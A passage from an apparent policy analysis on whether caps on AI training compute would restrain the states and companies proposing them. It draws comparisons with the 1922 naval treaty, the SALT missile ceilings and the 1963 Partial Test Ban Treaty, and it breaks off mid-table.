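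The figures do not quite fit the explanation that each company simply prefers the measure that spares it. Anthropic wants developers to track capability after training as well as loss, yet on Anthropic's own index its best released model scores 179.4, against 176.4 for OpenAI's. Anthropic would therefore reach a capability limit first, unless the gap arises only because it tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them. Pachocki had also already listed the neglect of later training among the weaknesses of his own idea.

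Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still thought a loss limit would be worth having. Their main worry was that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that AI could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone stole the methods. Such a limit might restrict a developer's models but not its research.

### Telling self-interest from caution

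A state may have unselfish reasons to propose a limit above its own plans, since the dangerous level may really lie there. Aguirre, who proposed a cap of 10^27, had no training runs to protect. A limit that hurts the proposer doesn't prove good faith either. As the payoff example showed, a leader preoccupied with its rival might accept a very strict cap because it would hurt the rival too.

How a government chose its limit and what it does when circumstances change would be better evidence. A government that chose its limit for safety should be able to explain which danger begins at that level, and should revise the limit when evidence about that danger changes. If the limit instead rises whenever the government's own plans do, self-interest is the more likely explanation. It would also help if the government opened its plans to inspection before the bargaining, since that would make exaggeration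 harder, and if it accepted a limit in a second unit that restricted it more.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, a rule that would restrict American companies immediately. They would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, and no company could claim that it had already planned to do this.

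At the other extreme, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It contains no number, unit or date, so it sets no limit that could bind anyone and there is no headroom to calculate. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

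This is what one would expect from companies seeking credit for restraint without giving anything up, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But sincere signatories could have written the same text. If slowing down alone means losing to a less careful competitor, it makes sense to ask first for tools that would let everyone slow down together. Those tools would probably include ways to check what companies are training, which would also make it harder for the signatories' own employers to hide their plans. The statement therefore does little to show which motive the signatories had.

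Anthropic's conduct that autumn is more informative because the company risked losing ground to competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

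Self-interest could explain part of this, since better security also protects Anthropic's own models from theft, and Amodei still rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". Outsiders also can't easily verify how much a six-week delay slows the company, because the original schedule was private. A company could announce a delay to a date it had expected all along, though there is no sign that Anthropic did so. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and they might be able to verify the delay if they can see the original schedule.

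## Did treaty ceilings on warships and missiles restrain planned forces?

The naval treaty of 1922 made its signatories give up battleships they had already begun to build, but the missile ceilings of 1972 and 1974 did not affect most American programmes. The ceilings probably restrained the Soviet Union more, though the evidence for that comes mainly from American estimates. Governments normally keep secret what they would have built without a treaty, but the United States has declassified many of its papers on the missile talks of the 1970s, which allow a rough comparison between its plans and the limits it accepted.

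### Battleships and the Japanese ratio

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington with a proposal that surprised the other delegations. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he wanted the naval powers to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap existing ones that he listed, and keep their fleets to a fixed ratio. Britain and the United States would have equal tonnage, and Japan would have 60% as much as each. Japan wanted 70%, which its naval planners considered the minimum needed to defeat an American fleet arriving after a long Pacific crossing.

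The two sides were arguing over a small difference in tonnage. The treaty eventually allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. At 70%, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

Japan accepted 60% in return for a British and American promise to limit the defences of their bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse the money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway, but the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American commentary from April 1922 republished by Teaching American History, dismissed the argument over 60% or 70% as a "cloud of dust" that concealed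 Japan's real objective.

Hughes also knew how far he could push Japan, because a code-breaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley, known as the Black Chamber, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* history series records that the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The Americans could then refuse 70% with little fear that Japan would walk out. We can't tell how much the code-breaking helped them, because Japan also received the limits on bases and might have settled for 60% on those terms even if its messages had stayed secret.

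For capital ships, the treaty clearly restrained its signatories. Its text, hosted by San Diego State University, required Britain, Japan and the United States to dispose of all capital ships, built or under construction, except those it listed. Japan kept the new battleship Mutsu, and Britain and the United States received extra ships to match. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the US Navy's senior advisory body, Hughes's plan halted battle fleets at about half the level the Board had first proposed, and the Board protested in vain.

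But the Board's proposal was only what the admirals wanted, and Congress might never have paid for it. The unfinished ships are better evidence of restraint, because governments had already spent money on them.

The limits on aircraft carriers were much looser. Britain and the United States could each have 135,000 tons and Japan 81,000. The US Navy had only one small experimental carrier at the time, so it could build for years before reaching its limit.

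### How the cruiser limit became a target

The delegates also tried to limit smaller warships, but the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the dispute grew so heated that they dropped any limit on the number of such ships or their total tonnage. They limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. They based these figures on Britain's Hawkins class, cruisers of just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, so Britain could keep its biggest modern cruisers.

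Most other recent cruisers were much smaller, and navies soon began building up to the limit. Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland, later complained that the limit had immediately made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and forced all future cruisers to be 10,000 tons. His remarks are reported in *New Cruisers*, a newspaper article in the Papers Past archive.

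A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser risked having it meet a larger, better-armed one. The treaty set a ceiling on total battleship tonnage, so a navy that built larger battleships could build fewer of them. Cruisers had no such ceiling, so money was the only reason to build a smaller one. The Hawkins class might have led rivals to build larger cruisers even without a treaty, but with the treaty, every navy knew what size to expect from the others.

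Total cruiser fleets did not grow as a result. The same newspaper report quotes the journalist Archibald Hurd as saying that Britain had 110 cruisers before the First World War and another 17 under construction. The number afloat was by then far smaller and, in Europe, still falling. Most of that decline came from the end of the war, and Hurd's figures are not evidence that the treaty caused it.

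The AI caps compared in the first section resemble the cruiser limit because they restrict the size of each training run, not the number of runs. A cap at 10^25 FLOP could become the standard size for every developer that can afford it, including some that had planned smaller models. This would matter most for fast followers. The leading developers already plan larger runs, so the cap would make them scale back.

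### The missile freeze of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in May 1972. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and was called the Interim Agreement because it would last only five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty.

The agreement froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, most of which were underground silos. It let both countries add missiles on submarines only if they dismantled older launchers. The table gives the starting numbers and limits from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The last column comes from American briefing notes of the time.

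| Launchers | Starting number | Limit | What US officials expected without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | No increase |
| Soviet, land-based | 1,618 | 1,618 | Possibly more, but intentions unknown |
| US, on submarines | 656 | 710 | No new submarines before 1978 |
| Soviet, on submarines | 740 | 950 | Possibly over 1,000 within five years |

None of these limits restrained American plans. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a secret paper now in the National Security Archive, President Richard Nixon's officials wrote that they had no plans to build more land-based launchers and that their next missile submarine, later called Trident, was not due until the 1980s. They expected the agreement to interrupt Soviet programmes and leave American ones untouched. An internal defence of the agreement, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian,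 likewise described Trident as "fully protected".

Officials wrote the briefing notes to win over critics who thought the agreement favoured Moscow, so they had reason to play down anything the United States gave up. But the claim fits the record. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had not added launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year.

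That trend suggests the freeze restrained Soviet forces, though nobody in Washington knew by how much. The notes estimate that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine modern missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, compared with the 62 that the agreement allowed. According to the notes, the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles than it already had, in which case the freeze did not restrain that force.

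Supporters and critics of the agreement often judged it against different baselines. According to an assessment from the period, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters compared the limits with the forces they expected in five years without a deal, and deliberately ignored the forces that existed when the talks began. By that comparison, the agreement stopped a Soviet build-up. Critics compared the two sides' limits, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States.

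Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had another reason to accept undemanding terms. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a book chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that the details mattered little to them as long as they had a deal before the 1972 election. Such a deal offered them the kind of credit for signing that the payoff example represented as 0.05.

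### Warheads under the freeze

The agreement did not limit warheads, and engineers had recently learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. According to the briefing notes, MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. The submarine-launched Poseidon missile could carry ten warheads, so the 496 Poseidons the United States planned could carry up to 4,960, compared with 496 on the same number of single-warhead missiles.

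By American government counts, the United States had somewhat under 6,000 strategic warheads, including those on bombers, in 1972 and over 9,000 by 1979. The Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000 in the same period. Both countries stayed within the launcher limits.

The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II* reports a criticism that the talks made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs (missiles with several independently targeted warheads) unrestricted. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so whoever strikes first gains more. The freeze on launchers may also have made MIRVs more attractive, since a country that cannot add launchers has to add warheads to increase its force. But the American MIRV programme was under way before the agreement, so much of the growth in warheads would have happened anyway.

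Accounts differ on whether the negotiators could have stopped MIRVs. Nixon's officials maintained that a ban was unobtainable. They had proposed limiting testing and deployment, while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but would not allow the inspections needed to check production. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center study of these decisions, puts more blame on Washington and calls its policy the "MIRV mistake".

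A cap on training compute would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms could get more capability from a fixed amount of compute, just as MIRVs let a fixed number of launchers deliver more warheads. A state ahead in algorithms would have good reason to accept a freeze on compute, as the United States accepted a freeze on launchers when it was ahead in MIRVs.

### Vladivostok and a limit fitted to American plans

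In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of the next treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* allowed each country 2,400 launchers, a total that now included heavy bombers as well as land-based and submarine missiles. No more than 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs.

Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, had told Ford before the summit that the 1,320 limit "incorporates our plans" for the Minuteman, Poseidon and Trident missiles. The remark appears in a briefing attached to the *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*. Three weeks after the summit, a paper by two of his aides seemed to contradict him. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974) reported that the limit would hold the Pentagon about 10% below its plan for 1,450 missiles with MIRVs by fiscal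 year 1983.

| Missile | Planned number with MIRVs, fiscal year 1983 |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 600 |
| Poseidon | 480 |
| Trident | 216 |
| Subtotal | 1,296 |
| MX | 154 |
| Total | 1,450 |

The breakdown suggests that both statements were right. The three programmes Kissinger named add up to 1,296, which is 24 below the limit. The excess comes entirely from the MX, a large new missile that was still in development. American officials had proposed the 1,320 limit themselves, and it left their established programmes less than 2% headroom. A state that wanted to restrain its rival but not itself would choose a limit very close to this one. Even so, it would have forced the United States to choose between the full MX programme and some of its older missiles.

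The overall ceiling of 2,400 was even less demanding. The United States had about 2,300 launchers, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt acknowledged in a fact sheet for newspaper editors that there was "essentially no constraint" on its planned deployments. The United States would have to retire several hundred old launchers as new submarines and bombers arrived. Kissinger had earlier judged that even a ceiling of 2,200 would have almost no effect on American programmes in the near term. The Soviet Union, with about 2,500 launchers, would have to remove around 100. The trade magazine Aviation Week (1974) concluded that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

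Ford disagreed about the Soviet side, telling his advisers on 2 December that the limit was below even the lowest intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union would build, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974). William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said the same was true of missiles with MIRVs. If the estimates were sound, the ceilings restrained Soviet plans considerably. But when Ford asked how much of this he could publish, Colby warned that many of the projections were matters of judgement and open to attack. The officials also wanted material to defend the deal, and they had no Soviet planning document like the Pentagon's list.

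### Why the totals were equal, and high

Domestic politics shaped the ceilings at least as much as military planning did. The Interim Agreement had allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence, objected to this gap and persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty set equal limits for both countries. A full treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Pentagon's historians write that the administration saw Jackson as the key figure.

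In 1972, American officials considered three levels for an equal ceiling: about 2,200 (the American total), 2,500 (the Soviet total) and about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate because neither side would have to cut. He doubted that the Soviet Union would accept the American level, which would have required it alone to reduce. The eventual ceiling of 2,400 was closer to the Soviet total. Jackson's demand for equality therefore made a high ceiling more likely, although he and his allies were among those who criticized the result.

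Kissinger did not think equal numbers mattered. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, he told Brezhnev that he would personally prefer unequal totals, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVs for the United States. He admitted that the last 200 American launchers "would not be very good systems". The United States would have to keep some ageing B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines to reach 2,400. Ford replied that he agreed on the substance but could not sell such a deal at home.

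Once the ceiling existed, it became a reason to keep forces large. Ford told the National Security Council that the administration would now have to fight to keep American forces up to the agreed level. Kissinger added that if Congress refused to pay for them, the result would be "perceived inferiority". The United States planned to keep weapons of doubtful military value because a lower total would look weak. The cruiser limit had also become a target, but in that case navies built large cruisers because they feared meeting larger ones.

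Ford conceded at the same meeting that he would have liked a ceiling of 1,700 or 2,000. Kissinger answered critics of the high ceiling by arguing that the difference between 2,400 and 2,200 didn't matter in practice, since both countries could destroy each other many times over at any level. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, asked him not to say so in public while the defence budget was before Congress.

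### Carter's deeper cuts

Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted lower ceilings than Ford had accepted. In March he sent his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with two proposals, both recorded in a Soviet transcript, the University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). One would have confirmed the Vladivostok ceilings and postponed arguments about cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber. The other, which Vance called comprehensive, went much further. The table compares it with Vladivostok and with the SALT II treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979.

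| Limit for each country | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | No separate limit | 550 | 820 |

The limit of 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs would have hurt the Soviet Union most. In 1974 Kissinger had expected it to deploy at least 800 to 900, so the limit meant a cut of roughly a third or more. The United States had planned 754, counting the MX, and would have lost about a quarter. The bigger difference was that the United States would have cancelled a missile that did not yet exist, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop a deployment already under way. The Soviet Union would also have had to cut its largest missiles by about half, to 150, in a class where the United States had none.

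The limit was still above what the Soviet Union had deployed. According to a directive in the National Security Archive, American officials planned afterwards to study when Soviet forces would exceed 550. The limit therefore constrained only planned forces, just as a cap on AI training set above today's models but below next year's would constrain only planned models.

The Soviet leaders rejected the proposal. Their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already complained to Vance that a new American government was discarding what the two countries had agreed, and asked whether the next one would do the same. He had also objected to the treatment of cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead. When he and Vance met again in May, he called the proposals "one-sided", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side had also had little time to prepare. *Memorandum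 of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (Dobrynin, 1977) records that Vance described the American approach to the Soviet ambassador only a week before the March talks, and only in general terms.

The refusal fits the theory that states resist limits below their own plans, but resentment over Vladivostok and the dispute over cruise missiles could also explain it. The later treaty is stronger evidence, because its limit of 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs falls within the 800 to 900 that Kissinger had expected the Soviet Union to build under the Vladivostok terms.

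Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that SALT II's overall ceiling would require the Soviet Union to give up about 300 launchers, though some of these would be ageing bombers and rockets. The United States had about 2,150 launchers and could have added more. The treaty never came into force. Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its SALT II documents.

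### The case for high ceilings

Ford and Kissinger had a serious defence of the Vladivostok numbers. A government that does not know how many missiles its rival will build tends to prepare for the worst case, which alarms the rival in turn. Even a high ceiling makes this less necessary. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt argued in their fact sheet that without an agreement the United States would have needed to spend much more to match likely Soviet increases. Since the intelligence estimates of Soviet forces were all above the ceiling of 2,400, the agreement should have reduced the threat American planners prepared for.

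The agreement probably did make forces more predictable, but less so than the Ford administration claimed. Ford was using the agreement at the time to argue for a larger defence budget, and planners could infer little from the limit on launchers about how many warheads they would face.

Kissinger also argued that a high ceiling could be the base for later cuts. He told the council that while both forces were still growing, the two countries had no agreed number to reduce from. Gromyko made a similar point to Vance in 1977, saying the Vladivostok terms contained "bridges" to further agreements. Schlesinger expected critics to argue that the deal would weaken the incentive for reductions until 1980, because both governments could wait.

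Later events give the defence some support. SALT II lowered the ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250, and the START I treaty of 1991 lowered it to 1,600 and limited warheads to 6,000 by its counting rules. START I's negotiators could build on definitions and counting methods from the 1970s. But the deep cuts came 17 years after Vladivostok, when Mikhail Gorbachev led a Soviet Union that badly wanted to spend less on weapons. He might have agreed to similar cuts without it.

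### Counting missiles and counting training runs

These ceilings worked as well as they did partly because missile launchers are easy to count. A silo stays in one place for decades, and satellites can photograph it. The negotiators chose their units with this in mind. At Vladivostok, Kissinger said the Americans were counting missiles, not warheads, and Brezhnev agreed that MIRVs could not be counted anyway.

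Even the limit on missiles with MIRVs needed a special counting rule, because a missile in its silo looks the same whether it carries one warhead or ten. The Soviet side offered to count every missile of a type it had ever tested with MIRVs as having them, if the two governments could settle the cruise missile question. This would overcount the missiles with MIRVs, but neither country would have to look inside the other's missiles.

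A training run is harder to count than a warship or a missile because it is an event. It lasts weeks or months and produces a file that the developer can copy. The building where it happens looks the same from outside whatever the chips are computing. Inspectors who arrive a year later would have to rely on the developer's records, unless someone had monitored the chips during the run.

The closest equivalent to the Soviet offer would be to treat every cluster large enough for a forbidden training run as if it were doing one. Chips, like silos, last long enough for inspectors to count them. But many large clusters mostly run finished models for customers, so this rule would restrict far more than training.

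Complying with a cap on training would also differ from complying with a cap on missiles. A country with too many missiles can dismantle its oldest ones and keep the rest, as the Soviet Union could have done under SALT II, but a developer cannot offset a forbidden training run by giving up an old one.

Missile programmes also changed slowly enough for governments to set a ceiling close to their plans. In 1974 the Pentagon could list how many missiles of each type it expected to have nine years later, and American officials could propose a limit only 24 above their established programmes. AI developers can change their plans within months, so a cap set that close to them would probably be out of date before the treaty took effect.

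## Did the 1963 test ban forbid only what its leaders no longer needed?

A nuclear test, like a training run, is an event, so governments cannot enforce a limit on tests by counting objects. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The two superpowers still had some use for the tests they gave up, but they could do most of the same work underground, and did so for almost 30 years.

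Article I, reproduced in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, bans every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whether or not it is a weapon test. An underground explosion breaks the treaty only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. The treaty sets no limit on the size or number of underground tests.

### How underground tests escaped the ban

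The three governments first sought a ban on all tests, and they stopped testing in late 1958 while they talked. A full ban was hard to verify. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air, but an underground one looks much like an earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American papers, traces how this problem prevented a full ban.

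In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the scientists had assumed, which meant many more false alarms. The new estimates were wrong, but the work was so secret that nobody corrected them for several years. The American physicist Albert Latter also calculated that setting off a test in an enormous cavern would muffle it. In theory, a 100-kiloton bomb would give the same signal as a half-kiloton one, though several officials doubted that anyone could dig a large enough cavern.

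The negotiators then tried a numerical threshold. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons, because it thought it could reliably monitor tests above that level. The Soviet Union agreed, provided that nobody tested below the threshold while scientists worked on better detection. A summit in Paris that May was supposed to settle how long this pause would last and how many inspections each country would allow. The summit failed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

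For the next three years the two sides argued over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, by late in the year |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None needed if underground tests stay legal | None |

President John F. Kennedy had privately authorised a settlement at five inspections, only two more than the highest Soviet offer. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered Soviet weakness. He had some reason for suspicion, since President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get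 observers into the Soviet Union.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. According to the Office of the Historian, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague saw no point in arguing and said they would accept a ban in the three environments that needed no inspectors.

The treaty therefore covered the tests that each government could monitor from outside the testing country. This explains why underground tests were exempt even if no one set out to protect them, but the exemption also suited both superpowers.

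### The case that they gave up little

Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* counts 1,030 American tests, 815 of them underground, and 715 Soviet tests, 496 of them underground. Neither country tested above ground after the treaty, so at least 215 American and 219 Soviet tests came before it, and at most 815 American and 496 Soviet tests came after.

| Country | Tests before the treaty | Tests after the treaty |
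|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 215 | At most 815 |
| Soviet Union | At least 219 | At most 496 |

The American figures are loose bounds because the United States had already tested underground in 1958 and again from September 1961. (Some lists also give it 1,054 tests. As the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* explains, the US Energy Department later added 24 tests held jointly with Britain.)

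Figures in Burr and Montford allow a rough estimate for the two countries together. By September 1961 the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union about 70, and together they carried out more than another 200 by the end of 1962. Roughly 500 of their 1,745 tests therefore came before 1963, and about 70% came later. Their combined average rose from a little under 30 tests a year before 1963 to a little over 40 afterward.

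The timing also supports the sceptics. The United States proposed some form of ban limited to atmospheric tests in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet Union rejected it each time. The Soviet Union accepted the idea only after a long series of its own tests, which included a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961. By 1963 the United States had also finished a large atmospheric series. But Khrushchev had other reasons to change his mind, including the Cuban missile crisis and his worsening quarrel with China.

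American officials had prepared for a treaty that would still allow underground tests. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that underground testing would continue despite its higher cost, partly to improve the techniques in case atmospheric tests were banned. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He later told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would leave America with "an atomic technology which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". McNamara was trying to win over an angry ally, so he may have exaggerated.

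He had also concluded that a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in small, powerful warheads. Washington was apparently prepared to stop underground testing too, which counts against the idea that it would ban only what it could replace. It is less clear how serious Washington was. In 1959 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had argued for sticking to a comprehensive ban even if there was only a one in a hundred chance that Moscow would accept American terms, so that the United States would not be blamed when talks failed.

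### The case that they gave up something real

Many American officers and weapons scientists thought underground tests were an inadequate replacement. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing "in all environments". Edward Teller, the best-known scientist among the critics, wanted testing to continue and attacked the treaty in public.

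Missile defence was one of their concerns. The defences of that period were designed to destroy an incoming warhead by exploding a nuclear weapon near it, high above the ground. Engineers needed to know what such an explosion would do to the warhead and to their own radar, and a test in a tunnel could not reproduce those conditions. An American analysis published by the Office of the Historian linked an effective missile defence to atmospheric testing. It also considered a worst case in which the Soviet Union signed the treaty, prepared quietly, and began a large series of tests two or three years later.

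Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. In late 1961 American and British specialists feared that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States in two or three years if the Soviets alone tested in the atmosphere. In April 1962 a group of American analysts concluded that a decisive breakthrough was unlikely and that attackers could defeat a missile defence with decoys. The treaty barred both countries from testing in the atmosphere, which made the specialists' fear less relevant unless one of them cheated or withdrew.

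The Joint Chiefs eventually supported the treaty, but on four conditions: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. The first two protected underground testing, the substitute for atmospheric testing. To meet the third, the United States kept ships, aircraft and staff ready until 1993, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. It is unlikely to have spent this much if it considered atmospheric testing worthless.

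Fallout gave governments a different reason to stop. In 1954 an American test called Bravo was nearly twice as powerful as its designers had expected. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles to a dangerous level and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* recounts that public concern grew when it became clear that no region was free of radioactive debris. A US government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American deaths. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two countries that had done most of it, which would have been worthwhile even if it had not slowed the arms race.

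Public alarm also helps explain why the superpowers could stop at a partial ban. People feared the fallout more than the warhead designs, so moving tests underground removed much of what they objected to. Governments without nuclear weapons could still see that the ban was incomplete. At the United Nations, Iraq's delegate welcomed the treaty, which his country had been among the first to sign, but regretted that it left underground tests legal.

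### Could the treaty stop China?

Kennedy hoped that the treaty would keep China from getting the bomb. He told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the negotiations was to halt or delay a Chinese nuclear capability, according to a record quoted in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson's (2000) study of American policy towards the Chinese programme.

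Kennedy sounds less certain in two other notes of the same talk. Taylor (1963), in *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22*, wrote that the president hoped a ban "might act as a restraint" on China, and that he would lift it if China tested. The US State Department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22* (1963) records him suggesting that an agreement might produce pressure against a Chinese bomb. All three records show that Kennedy was considering China, but only one presents it as the main reason for a treaty.

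The officials who studied the question doubted that a test ban would stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 1962 a senior CIA analyst predicted that China would continue its weapons programme and that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough leverage to stop it. In February 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that a ban would not by itself be much of an obstacle to new nuclear powers, though it might make further measures easier. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a newcomer could develop weapons by testing underground but thought an atmospheric ban was worth trying.

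Kennedy was ready to go beyond diplomatic pressure, and told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". But Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted as many states as possible to sign the treaty so that China would stand alone in refusing.

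### China, France and India

China responded with a counter-proposal on 31 July 1963, before the treaty was signed. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. All countries would destroy their nuclear weapons and stop making them. As first steps, they would close foreign military bases, create nuclear-free zones, stop transferring weapons or designs, and end all tests, including underground ones.

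The last of these would have taken away the superpowers' substitute. But the offer put little at risk, because Chinese leaders could be confident that Washington and Moscow would not scrap their arsenals. Chinese engineers were also already close to producing uranium for a bomb, and China exploded its first device less than 15 months later. The Chinese Government's *The Atomic Bomb, Statement of the Government* (1964), issued that day, called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly. China had an obvious interest in saying so, although American officials had privately discussed similar aims.

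The United States did not abandon the treaty in response, despite what Kennedy had said in January 1963. China kept testing in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists. About half of its 45 tests were atmospheric.

France, which had tested its first bomb before the treaty, also refused to sign. Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, which implied American help with weapons. President Charles de Gaulle declined because the help would come with conditions on how France could use its weapons, which he considered incompatible with sovereignty. France then carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. A lagging state may therefore reject a leading state's offer to share a substitute for what a treaty bans, to avoid depending on it.

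India took a different route. It joined the treaty, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, and carried out its first nuclear test underground in 1974. It described the explosion as peaceful. That label made no difference under the 1963 treaty, which treats all nuclear explosions alike, but the location did. (India had stayed out of the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory.)

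India's test weakens the claim that the treaty shut latecomers out, because India had never tested before and managed to start with the more expensive method. The treaty may have delayed India or discouraged other countries, but it stopped none of these three.

### When leaders have a substitute

The test ban forced both superpowers to stop testing in the air, which they had been doing on a large scale. The ceilings set above states' plans, by contrast, did not require them to change anything. But the superpowers lost little from the ban, because they could still test underground. A newcomer without the money or skill for underground tests stood to lose much more.

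Negotiators may leave an activity out of a treaty because they cannot monitor it, and the exemption will favour whichever states are already good at that activity, even if nobody intended it to.

We can add substitutes to the earlier payoff formula by letting each state make up some of its forced cut in other ways. Suppose that under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the leading state can make up 80% of its cut, measured in factors of ten, while the others can make up 20% of theirs. These percentages are invented. The table counts only the part of each cut that a state can't make up, and keeps the original weights.

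| | No substitutes | With substitutes |
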